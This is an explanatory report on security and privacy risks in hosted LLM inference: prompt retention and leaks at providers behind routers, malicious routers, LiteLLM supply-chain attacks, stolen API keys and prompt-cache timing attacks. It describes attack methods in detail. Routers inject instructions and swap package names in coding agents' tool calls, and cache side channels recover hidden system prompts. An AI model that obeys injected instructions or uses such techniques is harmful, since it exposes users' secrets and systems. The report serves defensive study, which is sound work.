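Customers who use a router also have to choose the right setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes three OpenRouter settings. One restricts a request to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. Another excludes providers that may store data, but it is off by default. The third excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows those that store prompts without training on them.

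### A court order that overrode deletion

A provider may have to keep data that it wants to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

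The order covered API customers without a ZDR agreement and ChatGPT users on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. OpenAI told ZDR customers that the order did not affect them because the company had none of their prompts or answers to preserve. Customers who had relied on the 30-day limit had no such protection, although most of them had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The company said it would keep some data from April to September 2025 in a separate, restricted system. The period starts in April because OpenAI still held logs from the 30 days before the order. In November 2025 Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These were consumer conversations, not API data, but they illustrate the further risk that data a company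 stores for one purpose can become evidence in somebody else's dispute.

### How Dragos traced leaked prompts

The best evidence about what hosts do with prompts comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent widely used AI services nearly two million prompts with unique secrets planted in them. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the secrets included web links, server names, passwords and keys to AWS accounts.

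Such a secret is called a canary token. Suppose a tester sends one invented password to host A and a different one to host B, and puts neither anywhere else. If somebody later tries the second password on the tester's server, it must have come from the request to host B. The tester can then look up the exact request, its time and its privacy settings. A reused secret would be much weaker evidence, because it could have leaked from any request that contained it. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, explains that the AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts, so the researchers could watch a thief without risking real data.

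A token identifies the request, but several companies may have handled it, so the tester has to compare routes to find the source of a leak. If secrets leak whenever requests reach company C, regardless of the router used, and never when requests avoid C, then C is the likely source.

### Three breached providers

Dragos found that attackers had broken into three hosting providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The providers were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, so Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

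The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in a single request. The attacker stole every request sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. A rule that stops the model server from saving prompts does not protect them at that point.

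The thief tried some keys within hours. The thief used them to search the empty accounts for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. In total, AWS received tens of thousands of requests made with the stolen keys. On 1 November the thief began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer security, to check that the keys still worked.

At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Those providers may still have kept their promise to store nothing, because an attacker can copy a request while the provider is processing it, but the customer's data is exposed either way. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the three providers at once, since secrets from both were used on a single rented server.

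### Sellers who read the requests

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for model access, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who listed models cheaply, switched on ordinary request logging and read what arrived. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand, and then tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

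Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a different router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Even a customer who read the router's privacy policy carefully might not have known that a stranger would receive the prompt.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it could not identify, which shows how little a customer can learn about who handles a request. The finding doesn't show that the operators of these systems stole anything, since an unidentified system may belong to a legitimate supplier. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, and routers that rewrite traffic raise further problems.

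### The links opened by MiniMax's systems

The third group of leaks involved a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name. Between July and October, the laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The flags gave no visible protection, but the higher share does not mean that they attracted attention, since the flagged requests may have taken different routes.

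On 26 November Reuters identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026) relays the finding that an internet connection in Singapore opened links two or three days after the requests, but only when the requests had reached MiniMax's cloud. The pattern disappeared when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. This points to MiniMax's servers and makes the model weights an unlikely cause.

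OpenRouter began emailing warnings to its paying customers on 21 November. 송 reports that the email gave the delay as 40 to 130 hours and named three hosts that had forwarded MiniMax requests to MiniMax: Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake. The pattern was the same whether requests went to MiniMax directly or through one of these hosts. The same test on other models at these hosts produced no access, with one exception. Nobody used the AWS keys planted in this part of the study.

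Other events are harder to explain as routine link checking:

- Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the full version must have come from a stored copy.
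- After the automatic link opening stopped on 22 October, a program on another cloud service tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned. Dragos saw this only with MiniMax's models. It does not know who was responsible or whether they obtained any code.
- The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) also mentions unusual traffic from the Moscow region. The researchers connected it with the submitted links but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

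Like MiniMax, one large American provider returned to old links. It was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to its search endpoint. A search service may need to open a link to answer a question, but that does not explain visits two months later.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints. Some of those endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting the canary method for continuous testing, checking where hosts forward requests, and asking for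 validation before it restores any endpoint's ZDR label.

OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed. As Cornelißen points out, neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached. The 125 endpoints are a poor measure of how many promises were broken, because one provider can run many endpoints and some endpoints lost the label without any evidence against them.

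Several hosts described incidents of their own, with quite different causes:

| Host | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded saved prompt samples and searched them for credentials | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full security protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
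| Novita | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests on to MiniMax's own API | Novita gave no dates |

Strict deletion would have limited the damage at Together AI, where the attacker took saved samples, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents. ZDR would not have stopped the attacker at Phala, who could read requests as they arrived. At Novita, the outcome depended on what MiniMax did with the data.

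In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some to check for threats. It acknowledged that the affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said that it had recorded only links and internet addresses, had deleted the saved links and had disabled the system on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

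MiniMax's description of automatic checks fits much of the evidence. A scanner working through a log could open links days later from one connection, and Atlas Cloud said that the explanation matched its own findings. But saving links from ZDR requests is a form of retention, and a private link may give anyone who opens it access to a document. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempts to download code. The chat message suggests that a person could get at the saved link, which MiniMax's description leaves out. It does not prove that MiniMax kept the whole prompt, because the log of links could explain how the full link survived for 24 days.

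송 also reports an earlier, somewhat different explanation from MiniMax, which told StreamLake that its endpoint had content moderation switched on before 22 October and that it turned on ZDR afterwards. If so, requests with a ZDR flag were reaching an endpoint where ZDR was not in force. Startup Fortune, a business publication that 송 cites, reports that MiniMax connected its retention of prompts with China's content-moderation rules. Such rules could explain why a company stores text, but they don't explain why anyone opened the links days later.

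Atlas Cloud had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep requests from being processed in China. This did not prevent the links from being opened, or one from reaching people in Beijing and Shanghai. Atlas Cloud then stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed.

### What customers can do

Dragos recommends choosing the hosts behind a router instead of accepting its default pool, and testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go. It advises against reseller marketplaces. Sending sensitive material directly to the company that runs the model means fewer parties can copy it, although that company can still be breached or share the data.

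The simplest protection is to keep passwords, API keys and private links out of prompts. Customers can replace a leaked password, but they cannot take back a leaked medical history or business plan. Some governments therefore restrict what their employees may enter. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* cites guidance from Taiwan's Executive Yuan that bars staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, but can allow closed models on government premises.

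Customers can also plant canary tokens, such as fake keys, in their own requests and treat any use of one as an incident. They need to record when and where they sent each token, and the account behind a fake key must contain nothing of value.

### What canary tokens miss

A canary token works only if someone uses it. A host could store all prompts for years, let employees read them or train a model on them without opening a link or trying a password. Careful thieves may also recognise the token, or ignore the credentials because they want the business information in the prompt.

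Suppose an attacker copies a share c of a host's traffic and tries a share u of the secrets in it. A tester sends n tokens, each with the same independent chance of being stolen and used. The probability that the tester sees at least one used is then 1 − (1 − cu)ⁿ. With 1,000 tokens, an attacker who copies all the traffic and tries 1% of the secrets is almost certain to be caught. If the attacker copies 1% of the traffic and still tries 1% of the secrets, the probability falls to about 10%. If the attacker never tries a secret, the probability is zero, however many tokens the tester sends.

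Theft can also come in bursts, as it did in late October, so a tester who sends nothing during those hours may miss it. For these reasons, untriggered tokens don't prove that a provider deletes prompts. Dragos's results give a minimum number of leaks among the services it tested, but not the share of all prompts that were copied.

If a link planted in a prompt is opened, someone or something extracted it from the request, but an automatic scanner may have done so without a person reading the prompt. A login attempt with a planted password is better evidence of hostile intent.

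### A dispute over unpublished research

Ideas are harder to trace than passwords, because two people can independently have the same idea. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and a researcher from the University of Copenhagen shows this. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

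Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's October report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

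The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported in September that Anthropic had denied training Claude on user transcripts and said its biology team could not access them. If both claims are true, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the project through Claude's training or through biologists reading the transcripts. Independent discovery is also plausible, since both groups could have found the same system in the DNA of the same organisms.

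The Copenhagen team cannot check Anthropic's statement from outside. The similarity of the findings is weak evidence of copying, and the team's records cover only what it sent to Claude and when. Anthropic holds the evidence that could settle the matter, such as training data, access logs and the instructions given to the 950 agents.

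## Gateways, routers and stolen API keys

Some prompts in Dragos's experiment reached marketplace sellers who logged and read them. Any intermediary between a customer and a model can log and read prompts, and it can also change the model's answers. The danger is greatest when an answer contains a command that the customer's program will run.

### Why a router can read and change the traffic

To use a router, a customer replaces the provider's address in their program with the router's. The program opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, usually under the router's own account. As Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router therefore sees everything the two sides exchange, including tool calls and any passwords.

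A request may pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger supplier, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the model's host. The developer chose only the reseller, but the supplier, OpenRouter and the host can also read the prompt.

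A malicious router can copy passwords from the traffic without leaving a trace in the answer. It can add instructions to the prompt or send the prompt to a cheaper model. It can also rewrite tool calls. For example, when a model instructs a coding agent to install a well-known software package, the router can replace the package's name with a misspelled version that an attacker has registered. The command still has the right format, and the agent runs it with the developer's permissions.

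An ordinary API response contains the answer, the model's name and the token counts, and a router can rewrite all of them. Crosley's article summarises a study that passed altered tool calls to four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. None checked whether anyone had changed the response. A permission prompt or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) might still have blocked the altered calls.

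### Tests of 428 routers

That study is *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), by Liu, Shou and colleagues. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a sandboxed coding agent to each router, gave it programming tasks and ran every command that came back, while software checked for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also exposed canary tokens to the routers, including AWS keys and the private key to a small sum in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

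| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Took the planted Ethereum | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers that inserted malicious code make up 2.1% of the sample. Established services may have a very different rate. Most of the free routers ran one of two open-source templates, and the researchers did not test OpenRouter or large companies' private gateways. The table also does not show that paid routers are safer with secrets. If about 4% of paid routers misused AWS keys, the same rate as the free ones, there would be a 30% chance of finding none in a sample of 28.

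Nine is also a minimum, because a malicious router can pass a test. One changed nothing for the first 50 requests. Another acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with ten ordinary requests would have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues then studied how an honest-looking route can become dangerous. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use, and strangers generated 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens with it. They also set up decoy routers with weak security, which other people built into their own routes. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a criminal with the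 same decoys could have run code on the users' machines immediately.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 more conventional routers, which accepted cards or PayPal and sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if 2.1% of such routers inserted malicious code, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. The requests were also harmless, separate questions, so the test may have missed routers that attack only during longer conversations, or only when an agent is using tools or handling credentials.

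Wu and colleagues did find other problems:

- Four routers returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.
- Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions or false counts.
- Seven of the ten cheap routers gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about 7% of the time.

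The researchers could check account balances at six services. The charges matched the reported tokens at the advertised prices. At one service, the charges included the unexplained extra tokens, so a customer who only checked the arithmetic on the bill would have missed the overcharge.

Customers can filter commands before running them. In tests on artificial samples, Liu and colleagues got the best results by allowing only approved download sites and packages. This filter blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But it failed every time against an attacker who knew about it and worked around it, for instance by putting the malicious code on an approved site. Software that scored commands for suspicious features caught 89% of the simplest attacks but only half of the attacks that swapped package names, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

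### What signed responses would change

A digital signature could show that a command came from the model, which a filter that rejects dangerous commands cannot do. The provider would keep a private key, the only key that can produce a valid signature, and publish a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, which lets a recipient detect changes to a signed message.

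Liu and colleagues propose something similar for tool calls, and Guan has built a prototype that signs whole responses. A signed exchange would work roughly like this:

1. The customer's program adds a new random number to its request.
2. The provider signs a record that includes this number, a hash of the request and a hash of the answer.
3. The router passes on the answer and the signature.
4. The customer's program recalculates both hashes and checks the signature. It runs a tool call only if everything matches.

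If the router changed the command or added instructions to the prompt, the hash of the answer or the request, respectively, would not match. An old answer would contain the wrong random number. A router that used another company's model could not produce the named provider's signature. The program must also reject unsigned answers, because otherwise the router could remove the signature. For streamed answers, Guan links the hash of each piece to the previous ones, so a missing or reordered piece breaks the chain. Routers with a legitimate reason to edit can sign a record of their changes, and customers decide which routers they trust to do so.

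Signing would not protect customers against silent model changes, because a provider could run a quantised copy, add its own hidden instructions and sign the result. It would not protect secrets either, because the router reads the prompt before the provider signs anything. To protect secrets, Xie and colleagues run the router's text-handling software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the router's operator cannot read. The customer's program checks which software is running there before sending the prompt. The design needs no help from the model provider and added about six milliseconds per request, but it relies on the hardware being secure.

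Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls. One obstacle is that providers would have to implement signing, while most of the benefit would go to people who reach them through intermediaries. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues for protections that benefit users, routers and providers at each stage of adoption.

### LiteLLM and the risks of running a gateway

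An organisation can avoid outside routers by running its own gateway with a program such as LiteLLM, which is popular and open-source. The organisation stores its provider keys in LiteLLM and gives staff substitutes, called virtual keys. Staff never need to see the real keys, and administrators can manage permissions and track spending in one place.

The disadvantage of a gateway is that one machine holds the keys for every provider and handles everyone's prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, gateways can also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal systems. Someone who takes over the gateway can alter tool calls just as a dishonest router can. If all requests go out under one provider account, the provider may treat everyone behind the gateway as one customer when it separates caches.

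In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The added code collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). Accounts of the break-in differ. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes it to dependency confusion, a trick that makes an installer fetch an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token, which the attackers obtained by compromising Trivy, a security scanner. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

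Attackers could also steal keys through flaws in the genuine software. On 13 October the security company Check Point described two flaws that anyone with an account on a gateway could exploit. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) explains that one let users take over the gateway by changing administrators' settings and running their own code. The other let them redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the provider keys. Version 1.83.9, released in April, already fixed both flaws, so the danger in October was to organisations that had not updated for six months.

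Crosley describes a similar flaw that affected every final release before 9 August. It let any user with a virtual key make the gateway send its real provider keys to a server the user chose. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, so some attackers would not have needed an account.

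A second malicious release followed on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's own account:

- On 27 May, a developer accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that ran AI agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
- On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave control of every code repository.
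- The attacker collected more tokens, looking mainly for keys to model providers.
- On 21 October, the attacker published version 1.107.0. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.

The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is probably lower. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to.

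Operators therefore need to update promptly without installing each release the moment it appears. An organisation that stayed on an old version kept the known flaws, while one that updated automatically that morning received the malware. Crosley's *The Supply Chain Is the Attack Surface* recommends locking each package to an exact, unchangeable version so that an administrator can check a new release before switching to it.

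### How criminals use and resell stolen access

A provider treats anyone with a valid API key as the customer. Someone who steals a key can use whatever models, files and tools it covers, and the customer pays for every token. If the thief breaks the provider's rules, the provider may also block the customer's account. Keys can leak from public code, infected computers, and gateways and plug-ins that store them.

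Security researchers call the use of stolen model access "LLMjacking". Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that its security firm Mandiant investigated. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. These are the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the usual loss.

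Thieves typically start with a model provider's key or a stolen cloud login. They use it to look for more credentials and wider permissions, and some exploit flaws in routing software. Google has also seen them begin to specialise, with some groups breaking in and others selling the access. The sellers run gateways, known as "LLM Mixers", that combine many stolen accounts behind one address. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

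An earlier campaign had a similar structure. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. One group searched for exposed AI services, and others checked that the access worked and sold it.

Price attracts buyers. Criminal buyers also want to hide, because providers close abusive accounts and payments leave a trail, as Fishbein notes in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. Other buyers may think they have found a bargain, but sending their prompts through a criminal's router puts them at risk.

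### Which protections stop which step

Thieves can move quickly once a key is exposed. When the security company Entro Labs deliberately published working AWS keys, attackers began probing them after an average of 17 minutes, and after nine minutes in the fastest case, according to GBHackers (2025). The thief then looks for further access and either runs up charges or sells the key, until the customer notices and revokes it. Four common protections act at different points:

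| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials, which expire automatically | Later use and resale | Use before they expire, or by a thief who can request new ones |
| Key scoping, which limits what a key can do | Access to other models, data and systems | Anything the key is allowed to do |
| Spending caps | Further charges above the limit | Data theft and misuse below the limit |
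| Log alerts | Continued use, if someone responds | Everything before the response, and use too small to notice |

At $100,000 a day, a thief spends about $70 a minute. If the stolen credential expired after an hour and the thief could not renew it, the loss would be about $4,200. A daily cap of $1,000 would take effect after about 14 minutes, but it would also stop the customer's own service. If nobody read an alert for 12 hours, the thief could run up $50,000 in charges. Customers need to check that a cap blocks requests, since some budget settings only send a warning.

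A cap on model spending is not enough, and would not have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM. If the master key had expired within a few weeks, it would have been useless by October. If the GitHub token had been limited to the one repository the agents needed, it would not have given the attacker control over releases. An alert about unusual use of either credential could have exposed the intruder during the 11 days before the malicious release.

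## Shared prompt caches and the timing differences they cause

A customer of a hosted API can learn something about other customers' prompts by timing the responses to its own. This is possible because of prefix caching, which reuses one prompt's KV cache to speed up responses to later prompts that begin with the same text. A fast response can therefore reveal that someone recently sent that text. Unlike a fault that returns the wrong cached data, this leak doesn't pass any text from one customer to another.

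### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same 5,000 tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how the engine vLLM finds a match. It divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels every block with a hash of its own tokens and the previous block's label. For a new prompt, the engine reuses stored blocks in order until it reaches a label that differs, then computes everything from that block on. Changing the first word of a prompt therefore prevents any reuse, but if only the last sentence changes, the engine can still reuse nearly all of the stored blocks.

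Engineers call a match a hit and the absence of one a miss. A hit skips part of prefill, so it shortens the time to first token (TTFT):

TTFT ≈ overhead + (prompt tokens − cached tokens) ÷ prefill speed

Suppose a prompt has 6,000 tokens, the prefill speed is 10,000 tokens per second, and the overhead, including the network, the queue and the scheduler, is 0.2 seconds. With nothing in the cache, the first token arrives after 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 seconds. If an earlier request left the first 5,000 tokens in the cache, the first token arrives after 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 seconds.

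Sun and Xiao measured a smaller gap with an eight-billion-parameter model on an L40S graphics processor. A cache hit of 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds, so a single 16-token block would save about one millisecond. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching reduces the time to first token on OpenAI's own service by up to 80%.

Some services report how many input tokens came from the cache, so an attacker whose requests reach a shared cache can read that number instead of measuring response times. OpenAI includes it with each response so that customers can check the bill, because it charges up to 95% less for cached input tokens.

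### What another customer can learn

Suppose an insurer's claims assistant starts every prompt with 3,000 tokens of confidential instructions. A competitor obtains what may be a leaked copy and sends it from its own account. If the service shares its cache between customers and reports a hit, someone else has recently sent exactly that text, so the copy is probably genuine and in use. An attacker who already has the exact wording of a contract could use the same check to confirm that somebody is working on it. A hit doesn't reveal who sent the text, and the evidence disappears when the cache entry expires.

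Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, test for this kind of sharing with two accounts of their own, which they call Alice and Bob:

1. Alice sends a long random text.
2. Bob sends the same text.
3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends a different random text.

If the responses to requests 2 and 3 show cached tokens and the others don't, Bob can detect what Alice sent. If only the response to request 3 shows them, the cache is working but Bob cannot reach Alice's entry. If no response shows them, the test is inconclusive, because the service may never have stored the text. Using random text rules out an accidental match with a stranger's prompt.

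An attacker who can check guesses in small steps can recover text from these yes-or-no answers. Suppose the attacker knows how a prompt begins, and each of the next four words is one of ten possibilities. Guessing all four together could take 10⁴ = 10,000 attempts. If the attacker can use the cache to check each word separately, 40 attempts are enough, because the attacker settles the first word before trying the second. With m candidates for each of n positions, the maximum falls from mⁿ guesses to m × n.

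The engine may cache an attacker's wrong guess like any other prompt, so sending that guess again can produce a cache hit even if the victim never used those words.

### Laboratory attacks

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on open-source serving software, including SGLang, in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. They first measured typical response times to set a threshold between cache hits and misses, then searched for the prompt one token at a time. Their classifier was 99% accurate at judging whether a single token had matched. The search recovered hidden system prompts with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 requests per token. At that rate, a 200-token prompt would take about 22,000 requests.

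PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented in the 2025 paper *I Know What You Asked*, relies on the order of responses. SGLang could be set to serve waiting requests with the longest cached match first. An attacker who sent several guesses together could therefore tell which one matched from the order of the responses, which is easier to detect than a difference of a few milliseconds. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* lists PromptPeek's reported success rates as 99% for a user's input, 98% for a prompt template and 95% for a whole prompt, at 148 to 306 requests per token. The attack depends on that scheduling rule, so an engine that serves requests in order of arrival does not leak in the same way.

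The success of timing attacks also depends heavily on the model. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reran Song and colleagues' attack on three models, allowing up to 1,000 requests to find a secret whose first token was one of 467 candidates. The attack succeeded in 92.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 33.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.2% on Qwen1.5-1.8B. Prefill is so fast on a small model that ordinary timing variation hides the time saved by a cache hit. The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which favoured the attacker.

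Hits in a semantic cache are easier to detect, because the service returns a stored answer without running the model. Yan and Zhang measured timing differences of 70 to 450 milliseconds. Song and colleagues could tell a hit from a miss with 81.4% accuracy in one trial and 95.4% after five. A semantic cache also matches similar questions, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words.

### Audits of commercial services and gateways

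In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which were almost certain not to match anyone else's. To attempt a cache hit, they sent a prompt up to 25 times from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. To get a cache miss, they sent a new random prompt. They collected 250 response times for each case and found the time cutoff at which the share of faster responses differed most between the two. They reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

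Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache across all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this applied to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. The caches for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were each shared only among users in the same organisation. The researchers gave the providers at least 60 days to respond before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or clarifying their documentation.

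Gateways partly undid those fixes, because a provider that keeps one cache per organisation may treat all of a gateway's customers as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with three providers in November and December 2025. It compared direct access, OpenRouter with OpenRouter's provider keys, and OpenRouter with users' own keys. Each test used 250 pairs of requests with 4,096-token prompts.

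| Provider | Direct, different accounts | OpenRouter's keys, different accounts | Users' own keys through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every request reported cached tokens | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear timing difference | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests reported cached tokens | No sharing found |

The Groq result shows why auditors should check more than timing. Response times alone did not pass Fahey's statistical threshold, but the token counts were conclusive. When a single account repeated its own prompts directly at Groq, cache hits took an average of 0.77 seconds, longer than the 0.46 seconds for misses.

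Fahey tested one model per provider. In a later, broader study, Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate provider key by default, and when customers shared a key, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts. On OpenRouter, they found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested. Those 12 accounted for 33.7% of the token volume in the study's sample.

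On one live route, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The text held only 16 bits of information, about as much as a random number between 1 and 65,536. This shows that step-by-step recovery can work on a commercial route, but recovering a confidential document would require far more guesses. The researchers controlled both accounts throughout, as in the audits by Fahey and by Gu and colleagues, so none of these audits is evidence that anyone has stolen a real customer's prompt this way.

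A router cannot always give each customer a separate cache by opening more accounts. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI didn't sell extra organisations through self-service, and that Anthropic allowed at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A router with more customers than separate caches has to make some customers share one, unless it can pass each customer's identity to the provider in a form that the provider uses to separate cached prompts.

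### Current cache boundaries

According to their own documentation, the largest providers now give direct customers some protection. OpenAI does not share caches across organisations or processing regions. Anthropic's *prompt caching* says that its own API separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Microsoft's *prompt caching* says that the in-memory cache for OpenAI models on Azure is limited to one Azure subscription. Google Cloud's *prompt caching*, which covers Claude models, says that the cache is limited to one project.

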